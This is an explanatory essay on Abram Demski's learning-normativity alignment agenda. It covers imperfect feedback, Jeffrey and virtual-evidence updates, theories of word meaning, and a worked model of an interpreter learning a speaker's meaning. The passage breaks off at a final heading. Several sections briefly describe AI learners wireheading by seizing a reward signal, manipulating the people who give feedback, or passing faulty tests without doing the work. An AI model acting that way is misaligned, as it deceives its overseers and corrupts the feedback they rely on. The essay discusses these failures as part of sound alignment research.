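# Abram Demski's learning normativity agenda applied to language and meaning

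## The agenda: learning correct behaviour when no feedback is fully trusted

Learning normativity is a research agenda in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people would want on reflection. Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in November 2020 in a forum post, *Learning Normativity*. The agenda's aim is to work out how a machine could learn to behave correctly when any rule, example, reward or teacher's judgement it learns from may be wrong. Demski's main example was human language, because children learn to speak correctly from similarly unreliable sources. He developed the idea in a series of posts, *Pointing at Normativity*, and in February 2021 another forum user, apparently Bunthut, built a small formal model of the language case.

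Machine learning systems are trained to reduce a loss function, a numerical measure of error, but the people who write one rarely capture everything they care about. A slightly wrong measure does little harm when the learner is weak, but a strong learner finds ways to reduce the measured error without doing what people intended, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Demski assumes that no measure or teacher will ever be perfect, however much we improve them, and asks what learning would have to look like in that case.

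### Correct behaviour as a target

Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, whatever people are pointing at when they say "should". It overlaps with several things that alignment researchers had already proposed to teach machines. Value learning tries to infer what people want and then maximise it. Demski argues that norms come out of complicated negotiation between people, so there may be no set of values that the norms maximise. Imitation learning copies what people do, which carries a lot of information about norms, but people regularly break norms they accept. Approval-directed learning comes closer. It has a system choose the actions its overseer would rate highly, and Demski wants a learner to take verdicts of "good" and "bad" in roughly that way. He declines to make approval the gold standard, meaning a proxy that researchers agree to treat as the truth, because overseers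 misjudge too.

In *Normativity* (2020), a more philosophical post from the same month, Demski analyses the word "should". What a person should do depends on their goals and their beliefs about the world. Because people are unsure of their goals, it also depends on their beliefs about those goals, and because they are unsure how to turn all this into a decision, it depends on which theory of decision is right. Even if someone calls this list of inputs complete, a reasonable person can doubt how to use them. Demski takes normativity to be all the information people would get if they continued this analysis forever. A description of a person's values does end somewhere, in neurons and in what the person would actually do. Demski worries that many approaches to value learning settle for a description of that kind, such as what people say they prefer or what their choices reveal, and then hold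 it fixed.

### How people learn a language

A child hears mistakes along with correct sentences, usually without being told which is which, but still acquires a sense of correct usage. Demski describes this as close to unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in unlabelled data, except that the learner also has a notion that some of the data are wrong and should be thrown out. Children do sometimes pick up other people's errors, but the argument depends on the fact that speakers count this as a failure.

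Speakers also recognise correct usage better than they produce it, and can usually repair a sentence they have garbled. A learner with this ability can use its own judgement to train itself to produce better sentences than it does now. Explicit rules are of limited help. Native speakers can state some of the rules of English, and those rules usually apply, but children are mostly fluent before anyone teaches them grammar, and linguists are still trying to write down the rest of the rules. A large body of text, a native speaker's judgement and a grammar book each provide a lot of information about correct English, but any of them can be wrong about a given sentence.

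One commenter wondered whether all this happens because languages change, and suggested that a frozen language might have an adequate rulebook, like the one the Académie française tries to keep for French. Demski answered that the phenomenon would remain even if English were frozen today, because frequencies in text would still not match the rules exactly and speakers could still state only some of the rules. He granted that a learner that kept reasoning about how usage ought to go would end up changing the language.

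Jérémy raised a more damaging objection in a June 2021 review, written for a group with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, which argued that language as a whole has no single correct usage. Newspapers differ over how to treat facts, the norms of fiction vary with genre and even with the reader, and attempts to set rules for everyone usually have a social or political aim. This weakens Demski's account of superhuman performance. He had listed immaculate spelling, more exciting prose, clearer arguments and more accurate general knowledge as signs that a system had outdone its teachers, but these look more like success at several tasks than progress towards one ideal. The objection does less damage to his point about learning, because within one newspaper an editor can still tell a mistake from the house style, and the style guide does not cover every case.

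In 2020, Demski remarked that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, learns only by imitation and so should never exceed human performance. Developers now treat imitation of text as a first stage. They follow it with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that score well with human raters, other models or automatic checks such as a program's tests. Models trained this way make fewer slips than much of the text they started from, and they outperform experts on some tasks. But the scores are still proxies, and models still sometimes learn to pass a faulty test without doing the intended work.

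### Feedback that may be wrong

Demski turned these observations into a list of criteria for a learning system. He calls the most basic one "no perfect feedback", which means the system has to allow that any piece of data could be corrupt. Teachers make mistakes, dictionaries contain misprints and reward signals break. A related criterion, "uncertain feedback", would require the system to accept feedback that people only half believe, along with how strongly they believe it.

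Standard Bayesian updating makes that awkward, because it takes each new observation as certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that experience is often less definite. *Superconditioning* (2024), a paper on rules for revising beliefs, illustrates the objection with a dimly lit room, where an observer may be unable to determine the colour of a piece of furniture with certainty. Jeffrey's rule lets the observer move a claim to some probability short of one and then carries the change through to whatever depends on it. In Demski's example a teacher labels a picture 90 per cent cat, 9 per cent dog and 1 per cent anything else. The learner's new probability for some further claim A, say that the animal purrs, is then

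P_new(A) = 0.90 × P_old(A | cat) + 0.09 × P_old(A | dog) + 0.01 × P_old(A | other).

Virtual evidence, a concept from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, conveys only the direction and strength of the evidence. The teacher states how many times more strongly the evidence supports "cat" than "not cat", and the learner multiplies its own odds by that number. If the number is 9, a learner that starts at odds of 1 to 1 ends at 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, the same result as a Jeffrey update to 90 per cent. From other starting odds, the two methods give different results.

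| Probability of "cat" before the label | After a Jeffrey update to 90% | After virtual evidence of 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

In the bottom row, the learner already has excellent grounds for "cat" and the teacher agrees, yet the Jeffrey update leaves the learner less sure than before. To choose the right final probability for a Jeffrey update, the teacher has to account for everything the learner already knows, which Demski expects to be a big problem in practice. With virtual evidence, the teacher reports only the strength of the new evidence. Demski had made a related point in a comment on a talk he gave in June 2020, saying that an unexplained jump to 90 per cent conflicts with Bayesian intuition, while virtual evidence does not. Under both methods the learner can change its mind later. If it is 90 per cent sure of "cat", further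 evidence that favours "not cat" by 20 to 1 lowers the probability to about 31 per cent, whereas a learner that had accepted the label as certain would stay at 100 per cent.

Both methods still assume that the meaning of the label is known. People who call something "weird" often mean that it is unusual and sometimes mean that it is bad. People who say they do not understand a proposal often mean that they do not endorse it. Attaching a probability to the word doesn't help a learner that has the wrong meaning. Demski therefore asks for reinterpretable feedback, whose meaning the learner can revise as it learns more about the people who gave it. Such a learner might discover that one teacher's judgements get worse just before lunch, and give those judgements less weight. It could also keep what it had learned when it changed its ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world.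 If it decides that the division into fruit and vegetables is useless to botanists and cooks alike, it should still be able to learn something from the labels people gave under that division. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, a follow-up from December 2020, Demski added a requirement of robust listening, that the learner never reach a state in which it ignores human correction, and acknowledged that this requirement is in tension with the freedom to reinterpret feedback.

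### A new goal to specify at every level

A learner that has to work out what feedback means has no fixed loss function to train on. Demski generalises this problem in his criterion "no perfect loss function", arguing that designers' attempts to avoid it lead back to it. If they specify values directly, a strong optimiser exploits whatever they got wrong. If they have the machine learn human values instead, they must specify how it is to learn them, and that specification is a goal with flaws of its own. A learner that looks for values in a reward signal may do best by seizing the signal, which researchers call wireheading, or by manipulating the people who send it. Even a learner that can do neither cannot determine what a person wants from behaviour alone, because, as the researcher Stuart Armstrong showed, the same behaviour fits many combinations of wants and mistakes. Armstrong's remedy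 is to give the learner the right prior assumptions about people, but somebody then has to specify those assumptions or how to learn them.

The same regress arises with grammar. A programmer who cannot write down all the rules of English can train a system to predict text, but this training also rewards it for predicting typos. The programmer can have the system learn which texts to trust, but must then specify what makes a text trustworthy. Editors' judgements could provide that standard, but if two editors disagree, the system needs a further standard for weighing editors.

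Demski thinks each step up helps, because people can offer a rough loss function and some useful feedback at the new level too. But he sees no level at which people could specify a function they would trust a machine to optimise, so he wants learning at all levels. Training an infinite series of separate learners would be hopeless, so the system needs "between-level sharing", which means applying what it learns at one level to the others. Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, is useful at almost every level, and so is knowing what a malign hypothesis (one that pursues a harmful aim of its own) looks like. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski adds that the upper levels cannot be left blank. People can give explicit feedback on only a limited number of levels, and a learner that is very unsure how to learn will learn little from data at lower levels.

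### Feedback on how the system reasons

Some faults do not show in a system's answers. Demski holds that wireheading and manipulation cannot be addressed without process-level feedback, which is feedback on how the system reached an answer. Suppose people train a system by pressing a reward button. The hypothesis that best predicts the rewards is that they come from the button, which is true. The hypothesis people want the system to adopt, that rewards track something they value, predicts slightly worse because people sometimes press the button by mistake. More rewards of the same kind only strengthen the unwanted hypothesis. Someone who could criticise the reasoning directly could mark it as bad despite its accuracy. Manipulation poses the same problem, since a system that equates human values with human feedback has no grounds for rejecting feedback it obtained by manipulation. When a reader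 asked whether this was an established result, Demski replied that he had expected to find a citation for it but had not. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about how prediction works.

Demski asks for "whole-process feedback", which reaches every part of the system that can adapt its behaviour, including the parts that handle feedback. He explains in *Four Motivations* why it isn't enough to add a second component that learns from human verdicts to sort the first component's hypotheses into benign and malign. The second component's hypotheses are just as often malign, and nobody can give process-level feedback about that component.

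People cannot inspect every hypothesis, so the system also has to generalise from the verdicts they do give. Ordinary Bayesian learning can do this wrongly. Suppose a learner gives 20 per cent to each of two closely related malign hypotheses and 60 per cent to harmless ones, and a person finds and removes one of the malign pair. The remaining probabilities must again add up to one, so the other malign hypothesis rises from 20 to 25 per cent, when the discovery should have counted against it. Demski makes this point about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that spreads its belief over computer programs. When a program is deleted, programs that begin in the same way gain probability. Fixing this would require hypotheses that include ratings of other hypotheses, and he suspects that such a learner must violate Bayes' rule, since every observation would cause secondary shifts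 among the hypotheses that rate one another. His first design, which used recursive quantilizers (mild optimisers that choose one another's settings), met most of the criteria by his own scoring but failed on reinterpretable feedback.

### Whether a system needs every level

Jérémy noted that the original post never shows that the criteria are critical for safety, and pointed to the later post for the missing arguments. In that post, Demski derives the list from four starting points: the lack of a perfect loss function, the wish to recover from human error, the need for a theory of process-level feedback, and a purely theoretical ambition to extend learning theory. He says the criteria about imperfect feedback and imperfect loss functions matter less if one starts from process-level feedback.

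Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who covered the work for the Alignment Newsletter, was not convinced that a system has to learn at all levels. He thought a way of interpreting feedback could be good enough without capturing everything, and that merely treating feedback as uncertain often helps. His example was Boltzmann rationality, a standard model in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. He also doubted that people can give good feedback about very abstract levels, where they overlook things that a concrete case would make obvious. He asked whether Demski would accept a system that stopped at the fifth level if people could say nothing useful about the sixth or any higher level. Demski replied that if the only obstacle were working memory, the system should reason as though it had received the feedback that people with more working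 memory would have given.

Demski and Shah agreed about the facts of Boltzmann rationality. The model assumes that the best action is also the most probable one, which fails wherever errors outnumber correct choices, as they do in many experiments on human bias. Demski concluded that a very capable system using the model would reach badly wrong ideas about what people value. Shah proposed replacing the model as systems grow stronger. He thought a method need not work at every level of capability if people can notice when it stops working and can still fix it. He added that a simple training method can produce a system that reads people more subtly than the method does. A system trained under the Boltzmann assumption might learn to go by what a speaker evidently intends, and apply the habit at every level. Present language models handle loosely worded instructions easily, which supports Shah's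 point, but it is unclear how such a habit would hold up in a system much more capable than its teachers.

Demski said he would be happy with a solution at some fixed level if anyone found one. Otherwise, he preferred a system that people could tell everything they had worked out so far about what a good solution would look like. Under the agenda post, he had argued more strongly that people could not expect to find a better mechanism, because if they could say what made it better, they could tell the system, which would take it into account. This argument holds only if the system understands the proposed improvement as people meant it, which depends on how it works out the meaning of their words.

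## What gives words their meaning: evidence, inference or purpose

A machine could treat people's words as evidence like any other. On the signalling account of meaning, an utterance means whatever a listener can infer from it, much as smoke means fire. Demski thinks discussion of language on the forum where he wrote had long relied on something like this account. In *Signalling & Simulacra*, a November 2020 post in his sequence on normativity, he suggests giving it up.

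### Words as evidence

Demski was responding to Zack Davis's *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* (2020), which presents the account as a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and the receiver guesses the state from the signal. If both gain when the guess is right, they settle on a convention, and arbitrary signals begin to carry information. If the sender gains from wrong guesses, it has a reason to break any pattern the receiver could use, and no convention forms.

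On the signalling account, the meaning of a signal is just the change it makes to the receiver's probabilities. Suppose a speaker says "dog" while pointing to a dog four times in five and to a tree the fifth time. A child could conclude that the word means dog and that the speaker lies one time in five. On the signalling account, the word means an 80 per cent chance of a dog and a 20 per cent chance of a tree, so the speaker isn't lying when pointing to the tree.

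Davis's main example is a firefly entering a new patch of forest, which may contain a mate, a predator or nothing. Potential mates flash to show that they are there. Later, predators evolve the same flash, and eventually their prey adapt to the imitation.

| What the patch contains | Probability before a flash | After a flash, when only mates flash | After a flash, once prey have adapted to imitators |
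|---|---|---|---|
| A mate | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| A predator | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Davis first proposes that a signal is deceptive if it benefits the sender and lowers the probability that the receiver assigns to the truth. The earliest imitators' flash meets this definition because it lowers the probability that prey assign to a predator from one in six to zero. After the prey adapt, the same flash raises that probability to one in three. By this definition, the flash is no longer deceptive, even though predators still use it to lure prey.

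A reader of Davis's post showed that the definition, at least, can be improved. Suppose someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to lie north, south, east or west. Two-thirds of the witnesses want to help and one-third want to hinder. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker now gives south a probability of two-thirds and north one-third. The probability of the true answer has risen from a quarter, but the seeker walks the wrong way. If we look at what the receiver does next, we can still call the witness deceptive, and the adapted predators too. Lying is harder to account for, because a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, so the statement must have a content of its own.

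Davis reports a proposal by Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett that would supply one. They take a signal's content only from situations where sender and receiver share an interest, so the flash means "mate" and the predator misuses it. Demski found this promising but not quite right. It is hard to see how the sentence "our interests are not aligned" could get its meaning from situations where interests are aligned.

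The proposal also doesn't help with his other objection, that people convey more than they literally say even when they cooperate. In his example, Alice wonders why she never sees Cedrick any more, and Bob answers, "He's married now." Alice gathers that the marriage is keeping Cedrick away. Perhaps he is too busy, or Bob may be hinting that a married man shouldn't visit a single woman so often. Bob has literally said only that Cedrick is married, but the signalling account doesn't distinguish this from what he implies, since Alice can infer both. Demski argues that someone who understood language only this way could not tell "a implies b" from "a, and also b", because people who say one almost always believe the other.

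Demski mentions that the signalling account is also called "Gricean", after the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied hints like Bob's. The label is misleading, because Demski's objection applies to accounts that try to do without literal meaning, while Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2014) describe Gricean accounts as combining an expression's literal meaning with cooperative reasoning that builds on it.

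One reader, apparently Bunthut, replied that literal meaning is the part of an utterance for which speakers hold each other responsible. They cannot hold a speaker to everything a sentence suggests, because that would leave too few usable sentences to describe every situation, and if the norms kept changing to match listeners' expectations, they would never settle. So people choose to enforce only some of the associations. If Cedrick turns out to be single, Alice can accuse Bob of saying something false. If he is married but has stayed away because of a broken leg, Bob can protest that he never gave a reason. The reply explains well why a community would want a line between saying and hinting. But it doesn't explain how a learner could find that line, and people cannot enforce a statement's meaning unless they already have some grasp of what it says.

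Another reader thought the problem came from failing to separate conveying an idea from vouching for its truth. A listener can ask which idea an utterance draws attention to and then, separately, how much the utterance supports it. Fireflies can only signal that something is so, whereas people can raise an idea without asserting it. This distinction allows for lies, which convey an idea and are dishonest only in vouching for it. But it doesn't separate Bob's statement from his hint, since both convey ideas, and it assumes the listener can tell which idea a sentence conveys.

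### Inference and the "real" words for things

Another common account is correspondence, which holds that a sentence gets its meaning from its relation to ways the world could be. The philosopher David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example "Elvis Presley once visited Paris", which is true if Elvis went there and false otherwise.

In the comments under Demski's *Normativity*, Bunthut described a kind of belief that this account handles badly. Most children believe for a while that their own language has the real words for things. Other people have some idea of what the child is thinking, but Bunthut doubted that anyone could explain to a puzzled alien what "real" meant here. Once people clear up the confusion, they can no longer say what they used to believe. One response is that the child never had a belief, only a word with no meaning. That response is awkward for Demski, who wants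 a learner to be able to revise even its basic assumptions about how to think. He therefore has to allow that thoughts formed under bad assumptions can mean something.

Demski answered by describing how the child uses the idea of "the real word". The child thinks each object has a correct name, usually only one, and that people can find it out, for instance by asking their parents. On this view, foreign and invented words are incorrect, so it makes sense to scold people who use them and teach them better ones. Demski did not think any rigid formula could give the full meaning of "the real word", which people would have to work out through long deliberation about what it can be understood to mean. He described his view as broadly inferentialist, meaning that the content of a thought depends more on the inferences around it than on how it corresponds to the world.

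Bunthut broadly agreed with inferentialism but replied that a confused concept has no coherent use to describe. A person can go through a series of cases, adjust their reaction at each step in a way that seems right, and return to the first case with a different reaction. A child might start out sure that "dog" is the real word, then grant that French parents know what things are called and that a dog is the same animal in France, and end up denying that "dog" is the real word. An observer who described the child's concept as one whose verdicts are supposed to depend on the steps leading to them would be describing a different concept, one that isn't confused, because the child assumes that the steps make no difference. The observer could add this assumption to the description, then the child's views about the assumption, and so on. Eventually the description would include the reasoning by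 which the child notices the confusion and gives the idea up, so it would describe someone who was no longer confused.

Demski's answer still gives a listener much of what they need, such as what the child will say next and whom the child will correct. Bunthut argues that this doesn't fully capture what the child believes. I think the gap matters less for a machine that only has to talk to the child than for one that has to decide what the child would want on reflection.

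Inferential accounts also struggle with unconfused words. The Topos Institute's *Responsible mathematics and metaphors of semantics* (2023) accepts that a word's meaning lies in its inferential connections to other words, but points out that the inferences people can draw depend on everything else they believe. Someone who thinks whales are fish will infer different things from "whale" than a biologist does, so it is unclear whether the two disagree about whales or mean different things by the word. The institute concludes that nobody can fix all the meanings first and then check which sentences are true, because using the language settles both together.

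### Words as things with a purpose

In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), Demski adopts a third account, in which a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. The process could be a person picking words or a brain forming beliefs. He calls this perhaps his biggest change of mind in a year. Philosophers had already developed similar theories for mental states. Demski puts less weight on biology than they do, since they usually define a thing's function as what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*).

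Demski was trying to repair the comparison of beliefs to maps. A map means something only to the people who draw or read it, and if they understand it through beliefs in their own heads, those beliefs are further maps that need readers. Matching a territory isn't enough to make a map about it, because things can match by accident. Matching also works in both directions, since a territory carries exactly as much information about its map as the map carries about the territory, but the mapmaker alters the map to fit the territory. One reader objected that the regress comes back, because finding out what a concept was for means looking into the mind of whoever shaped it. Someone replied in the thread that some optimisation needs no mind, although for some questions the relevant history might then go back to the beginning of life.

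At least in simple cases, this account can distinguish what words mean from what a listener infers from them, which the signalling account could not. Suppose Demski notices that someone's hair is a mess and says so, only because it is noticeable. He chose the words to fit the state of the hair, so they mean that the hair is a mess. The listener may infer that he dislikes them, or that he thinks they are close enough friends for teasing, but he did not choose the words to fit either inference. The distinction is less clear when speakers have more social skill, because they choose their words partly for what the words will suggest.

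Lies are a harder case. In a later post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski considers someone who falsely says "the sun is green today". The speaker didn't choose the sentence to match the sun, but it is obviously about the sun. In 2023 he had concluded that no single thing deserves the name "meaning". Listeners care about the information they can extract from an utterance, what the speaker wants them to believe, and what the speaker is trying to represent. A liar tries to make listeners believe something the liar doesn't, which more or less defines lying but doesn't explain the lie's literal content.

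Demski explains literal content by appealing to the linguistic community, whose members keep words matched to things by correcting each other's mistakes, condemning lies and engaging in pedantry. If he says "wire" when he means a hose, a listener can truly say both that "Abram means hose" and that "wire" does not mean hose, because the community's efforts are stronger than his. This is close to the earlier suggestion that literal meaning is what people hold each other to.

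*Meaning & Agency*, from December 2023, adds a formal condition for treating someone else's state of mind as a belief about something. Demski calls the condition endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's belief about a coin if, supposing that Bob's probability for heads is p, her own probability for heads is p as well:

P_Alice(heads | Bob gives "heads" probability p) = p.

In his example, Alice and Bob both start at 50 per cent, and then only Bob sees how the coin landed. Alice doesn't know what he saw, but she would take his opinion over hers. Suppose Bob gives 99 per cent to the side he thinks he saw and is right 99 times in 100. When he is 99 per cent sure of "heads", Alice's probability for heads is also 99 per cent, and the condition holds. If she had wrongly taken his "heads" to mean tails, her probability for tails would be 1 per cent, and the condition would fail.

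Alice can therefore use the formula to detect a bad translation, but she has to come up with the translations herself. The quotation marks around "heads" stand for a mapping from Bob's concepts to hers. A reader said this mapping looked like the hard part, and Demski agreed that some such translation has to exist.

Demski then extends the condition from beliefs to choices. Alice sees Bob as pursuing a goal if she would copy his choice when pursuing that goal herself. Belief is the special case in which the goal is accuracy, which connects the formula to the purpose-based account. It also makes meaning relative to whoever is optimising, so scientists can mean one thing by "theory" while other communities mean something else. Demski accepts the odd consequence that when a liar claims to be very wealthy, the words get all their meaning, in Demski's technical sense, from the community and none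 from the liar.

The account has two further gaps. A reader pointed out that it doesn't fit commands, because people choose a statement to fit the world but give an order to make the world fit the order. Demski agreed that a full account should cover both, and the gap matters for his agenda because much of what people tell a learner is instructions. The second gap is whether meaning depends on history. Philosophers discuss this using Swampman, a perfect copy of a man that forms by chance in a swamp. If meaning requires a history of optimisation, Swampman's first thoughts mean nothing, although Demski suggests that his brain would soon begin to fix this by adjusting them to his surroundings. If thoughts only have to look optimised, then "1+1=2" means something even when drifting gas happens to spell it. Demski treats this as a choice between definitions. The same issue has come up for the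 internal states of AI models, where *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) looks for an alternative to theories that rely on a system's causal history.

### A sincere mistake

A sincere but false statement is a simpler test than a lie or a hint, because liars and hinters both have a further intention. Demski imagines a blindfolded person who is in Paris but believes they are in London. Suppose this person says, "I'm in London."

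The signalling account does worst here. On that account, if 95 per cent of the people who say this are in London and the rest are mistaken about where they are, the sentence means that there is a 95 per cent chance the speaker is in London. That meaning already allows for the traveller being in Paris, so the traveller has not got anything wrong. *Dialogue on what it means for something to have a function* likewise argues that theories of mental content that rely on signalling games cannot properly account for misrepresentation. The reader who proposed the responsibility view also suggested looking at whether speakers would agree with a sentence if asked, instead of at what they spontaneously assert. This would remove many stray associations, but the reader conceded that it fails when speakers are systematically wrong.

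An inferential account gives the sentence the right content. The traveller will conclude that they are in England and that the river nearby is the Thames, just as they would if they were right. People will also respond by telling them where they are, not what "London" means. The account is weaker at explaining why this is the right response. A traveller with enough false beliefs about London would draw very different inferences from the word, and at some point it becomes unclear whether they are still talking about the same city.

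Purpose explains the mistake most directly. The traveller chose the sentence to match their location, and it doesn't match. This case is hard to explain with a theory based only on the best overall fit between beliefs and the world, because the traveller may have a detailed mental map of their surroundings that is entirely wrong. The theory's defenders can answer that years of accurate beliefs fix what the map refers to, but Demski doubts that those beliefs must always outweigh the mistaken ones.

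But the traveller was trying to describe where they are, and they are in Paris. Purpose alone does not explain why the sentence is a failed description of Paris rather than a successful one in which "London" means Paris. Demski's definition relies on an "intended" correspondence between symbols and things, and the intention has to come from how the traveller and everyone else have used the word "London" before. Philosophers have long had similar trouble getting teleosemantics to assign definite contents.

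The formal version also needs an adjustment, because someone who can see the Eiffel Tower won't adopt the traveller's belief on hearing it, so the condition for endorsement fails for that person. Demski suggests judging from a person's prior (their beliefs before they learned the relevant facts) or from a deliberately more limited point of view. From either standpoint, the traveller's opinion is worth adopting, and an observer can read it as a belief about London and then discover that it is false.

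### Whether meaning is itself normative

Some philosophers hold that meaning is essentially normative, in that an expression can mean something for a speaker only if some norm governs the speaker's use of it. This sounds like Demski's view but is a separate claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) distinguishes the version in which norms determine what words mean from the version in which norms follow from meanings, however words come to have them.

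The philosopher Paul Boghossian gave the best-known argument that norms follow from meaning. If "green" means green, then a speaker applies it correctly only to green things. Boghossian takes this to imply a set of truths about how the speaker ought to use the word. Since every meaningful expression has conditions for correct use, every meaning would imply obligations.

Opponents accept that words have conditions of correct use but deny that these conditions create obligations. They argue that calling a use "correct" can mean only that it is true, without implying that anyone should prefer true uses. On this view, someone who calls a red object green has said something false but has not broken any duty that comes from the meaning of "green". Any moral or practical reasons to speak truly come from outside the language. Normativists reply that correctness is always a normative notion, and according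 to the encyclopedia there is little consensus on the question.

Demski's agenda does not depend on who is right. Someone could agree that a machine should learn correct usage from unreliable sources and still deny that the meaning of "green" obliges anybody to do anything. His later appeal to the community's policing of words is closer to the view that norms determine meaning, but he describes the policing as a process that keeps words accurate and does not argue that words need obligations to have meaning. Either way, a learner that hears the blindfolded traveller still has to work out whether the traveller is mistaken about the city or uses the word "London" in an unusual way.

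## A model that learns meaning from what the speaker says

A listener could ask the traveller what they mean by "London", but would have to interpret the answer too. The model that Bunthut apparently posted on 5 February 2021 is a procedure for interpreting remarks and explanations together. Demski's own designs had mostly been about choosing actions, not about meaning.

### Interpreter and speaker

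The model has two parties, a speaker and an interpreter. The interpreter receives a stream of observations, only some of which come from the speaker. It has a language in which it can express everything it believes, including statements of the form "this observation means that it is cold". Meaning differs from implication here, because dark clouds may imply rain without meaning anything. At the start, the interpreter has no beliefs that connect meaning to anything else. A separate part, the "epistemology module", forms the interpreter's beliefs about everything other than meaning, such as the weather.

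The interpreter begins with several hypotheses about meaning and a weight for each. A hypothesis lists what every observation might mean, including nothing at all, and how likely each meaning is. The interpreter then adjusts the weights on the principle that speakers are authoritative about what they mean. The blindfolded traveller can be wrong about which city they are in, but if they explain what they meant by "London", the interpreter should look for a reading that makes the explanation true.

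To do this, the interpreter first averages the hypotheses by weight, which gives it an overall view of what each observation might mean. Next it takes one hypothesis and one observation. It reads that observation as the hypothesis does, reads all the others according to the overall view, and works out the probability that what the speaker said about their own meaning is true. It does the same for every observation and multiplies the results to get the hypothesis's score. Once every hypothesis has a score, the interpreter updates the weights:

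new weight of H = (old weight of H × score of H) / (sum of old weight × score over all hypotheses).

The new weights change the overall view and therefore the scores, so the interpreter repeats the whole procedure indefinitely.

### Two remarks about the weather

In the post's example, the speaker makes two remarks. One may be about the weather, and the other about how reliable the speaker's reports of local conditions are. The interpreter assigns a probability of 50 per cent to each of two hypotheses.

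| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Weather remark | 90% "It's cold", 10% nothing | 90% "It's raining", 10% nothing |
| Reliability remark | 80% "My reports are always right", 20% nothing | 80% "My reports are right 60% of the time", 20% nothing |

The epistemology module gives a 10 per cent chance that it is cold and a 30 per cent chance that it is raining.

To score A on the weather remark, the interpreter reads that remark as A does and the reliability remark according to the overall view. There is a 10 per cent chance that the weather remark means nothing, in which case it can't conflict with anything the speaker says about their reports. Otherwise it means "It's cold". The reliability remark then has a 20 per cent chance of meaning nothing, which leaves no claim to check. It has a 40 per cent chance of meaning "always right", which is true only if it is cold. And it has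 a 40 per cent chance of meaning "right 60% of the time", for which the interpreter counts 0.6 if the report is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. With a 10 per cent chance of cold, that comes to 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42. Altogether, A scores

0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.42) = 0.4672.

(The post says at this point that A takes the remark to mean "It's raining". This is a slip, and its arithmetic correctly uses the figure for cold.)

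For the reliability remark, the interpreter does the reverse. It reads this remark as A does and takes the weather remark from the overall view, which gives 45 per cent to cold, 45 per cent to rain and 10 per cent to nothing. The claim "always right" survives if the weather remark means nothing (0.1), if it means cold and it is cold (0.045), or if it means rain and it is raining (0.135). These add up to 0.28, so A scores

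0.2 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.424.

A's total score is 0.4672 × 0.424 = 0.1981. The same steps give B 0.5536 on the weather remark and 0.5968 on the reliability remark, for a total of 0.3304. Since the two hypotheses started with equal weight, B's new weight is 0.3304 / (0.1981 + 0.3304), or 62.5 per cent. B's weight rises to 72 per cent after a second round and 79 per cent after a third, and it tends to 100 per cent with more rounds.

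An ordinary Bayesian learner that took these scores as its evidence would stop at 62.5 per cent. The rest of the rise comes from going over the same two remarks again. The post defends this by noting that the example assumes the interpreter will never observe anything else. An interpreter that expects to hear more should run the procedure separately for each possible future and average the results, weighted by each future's probability. If it expected B to win in 70 per cent of futures and A in the rest, it would give B 70 per cent now.

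### Which interpretations last

The post argues that the correct meaning will be a fixed point of this rule, because no slight reinterpretation would make the speaker's explanations fit better. An interpreter that starts in the right basin of attraction will therefore end up with the correct meaning. The post adds that there are only a few fixed points, so the starting weights don't have to be very precise. It does not test these claims on its example, and the calculations that follow are not from the post.

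The update has the form of the discrete replicator equation, which biologists use to model competition between types in a population. A type's share grows or shrinks with its success in reproducing, which depends on the other types present. If only one type is left, nothing changes, because the others have no members to reproduce. Similarly, a hypothesis that has all the weight keeps it, however badly it fits what the speaker says (unless its score is zero, where the formula is undefined). Being a fixed point is therefore no evidence that an interpretation is correct. It matters more whether the fixed point is stable, meaning that the interpreter returns to it after giving a little weight to other hypotheses. Demski noted a similar difficulty with his first quantilizer design in *Learning Normativity*, where he expected "lots of crazy fixed points" and wanted a way to steer between them.

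In the weather example, A is unstable. When the interpreter is almost certain of A, A scores 0.124 and B scores 0.289, so the odds of B more than double in one round. If B starts with 1 per cent of the weight, it overtakes A in the seventh round. When the interpreter is almost certain of B, B scores 0.374 and A scores 0.289, so B is stable. B also scores higher at every mixture in between, so any starting point except complete certainty in A leads to B.

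This is a problem if the speaker meant A. Suppose it really is cold and the speaker, who is always right about the weather, says so. The interpreter thought cold was unlikely, so it concludes that the speaker was talking about rain. A person who trusted the speaker might conclude instead that it was colder than they had thought, but in the example only the interpretation can change, not the beliefs about the weather. If the interpreter had instead given cold a 40 per cent chance, A would become stable, but the interpreter would settle on it only if A started with more than about 83 per cent of the weight. With a 90 per cent chance of cold, the threshold is only about 6 per cent. The correct interpretation therefore needs more starting weight when the speaker's message is more surprising, as corrections often are to the people who need them.

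The rule works much better when speakers explain their words directly. Suppose again that there are two hypotheses, one on which the speaker said "It's cold" and then "By that I meant that it's cold", and another on which the speaker said "It's raining" and then "By that I meant that it's raining". Each hypothesis now scores the square of its own weight, because each remark fits only if the other remark belongs to the same reading. If the cold reading starts at 60 per cent, it rises to 77 per cent after one round and about 97 per cent after two. This supports the post's claim that an interpreter with a fairly good idea of what someone means can use their explanations to improve it. But if the cold reading is correct and starts at 40 per cent, it loses weight just as quickly, because the interpreter mistranslates the explanation in the same way as the original remark.

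### Reading the speaker as saying nothing

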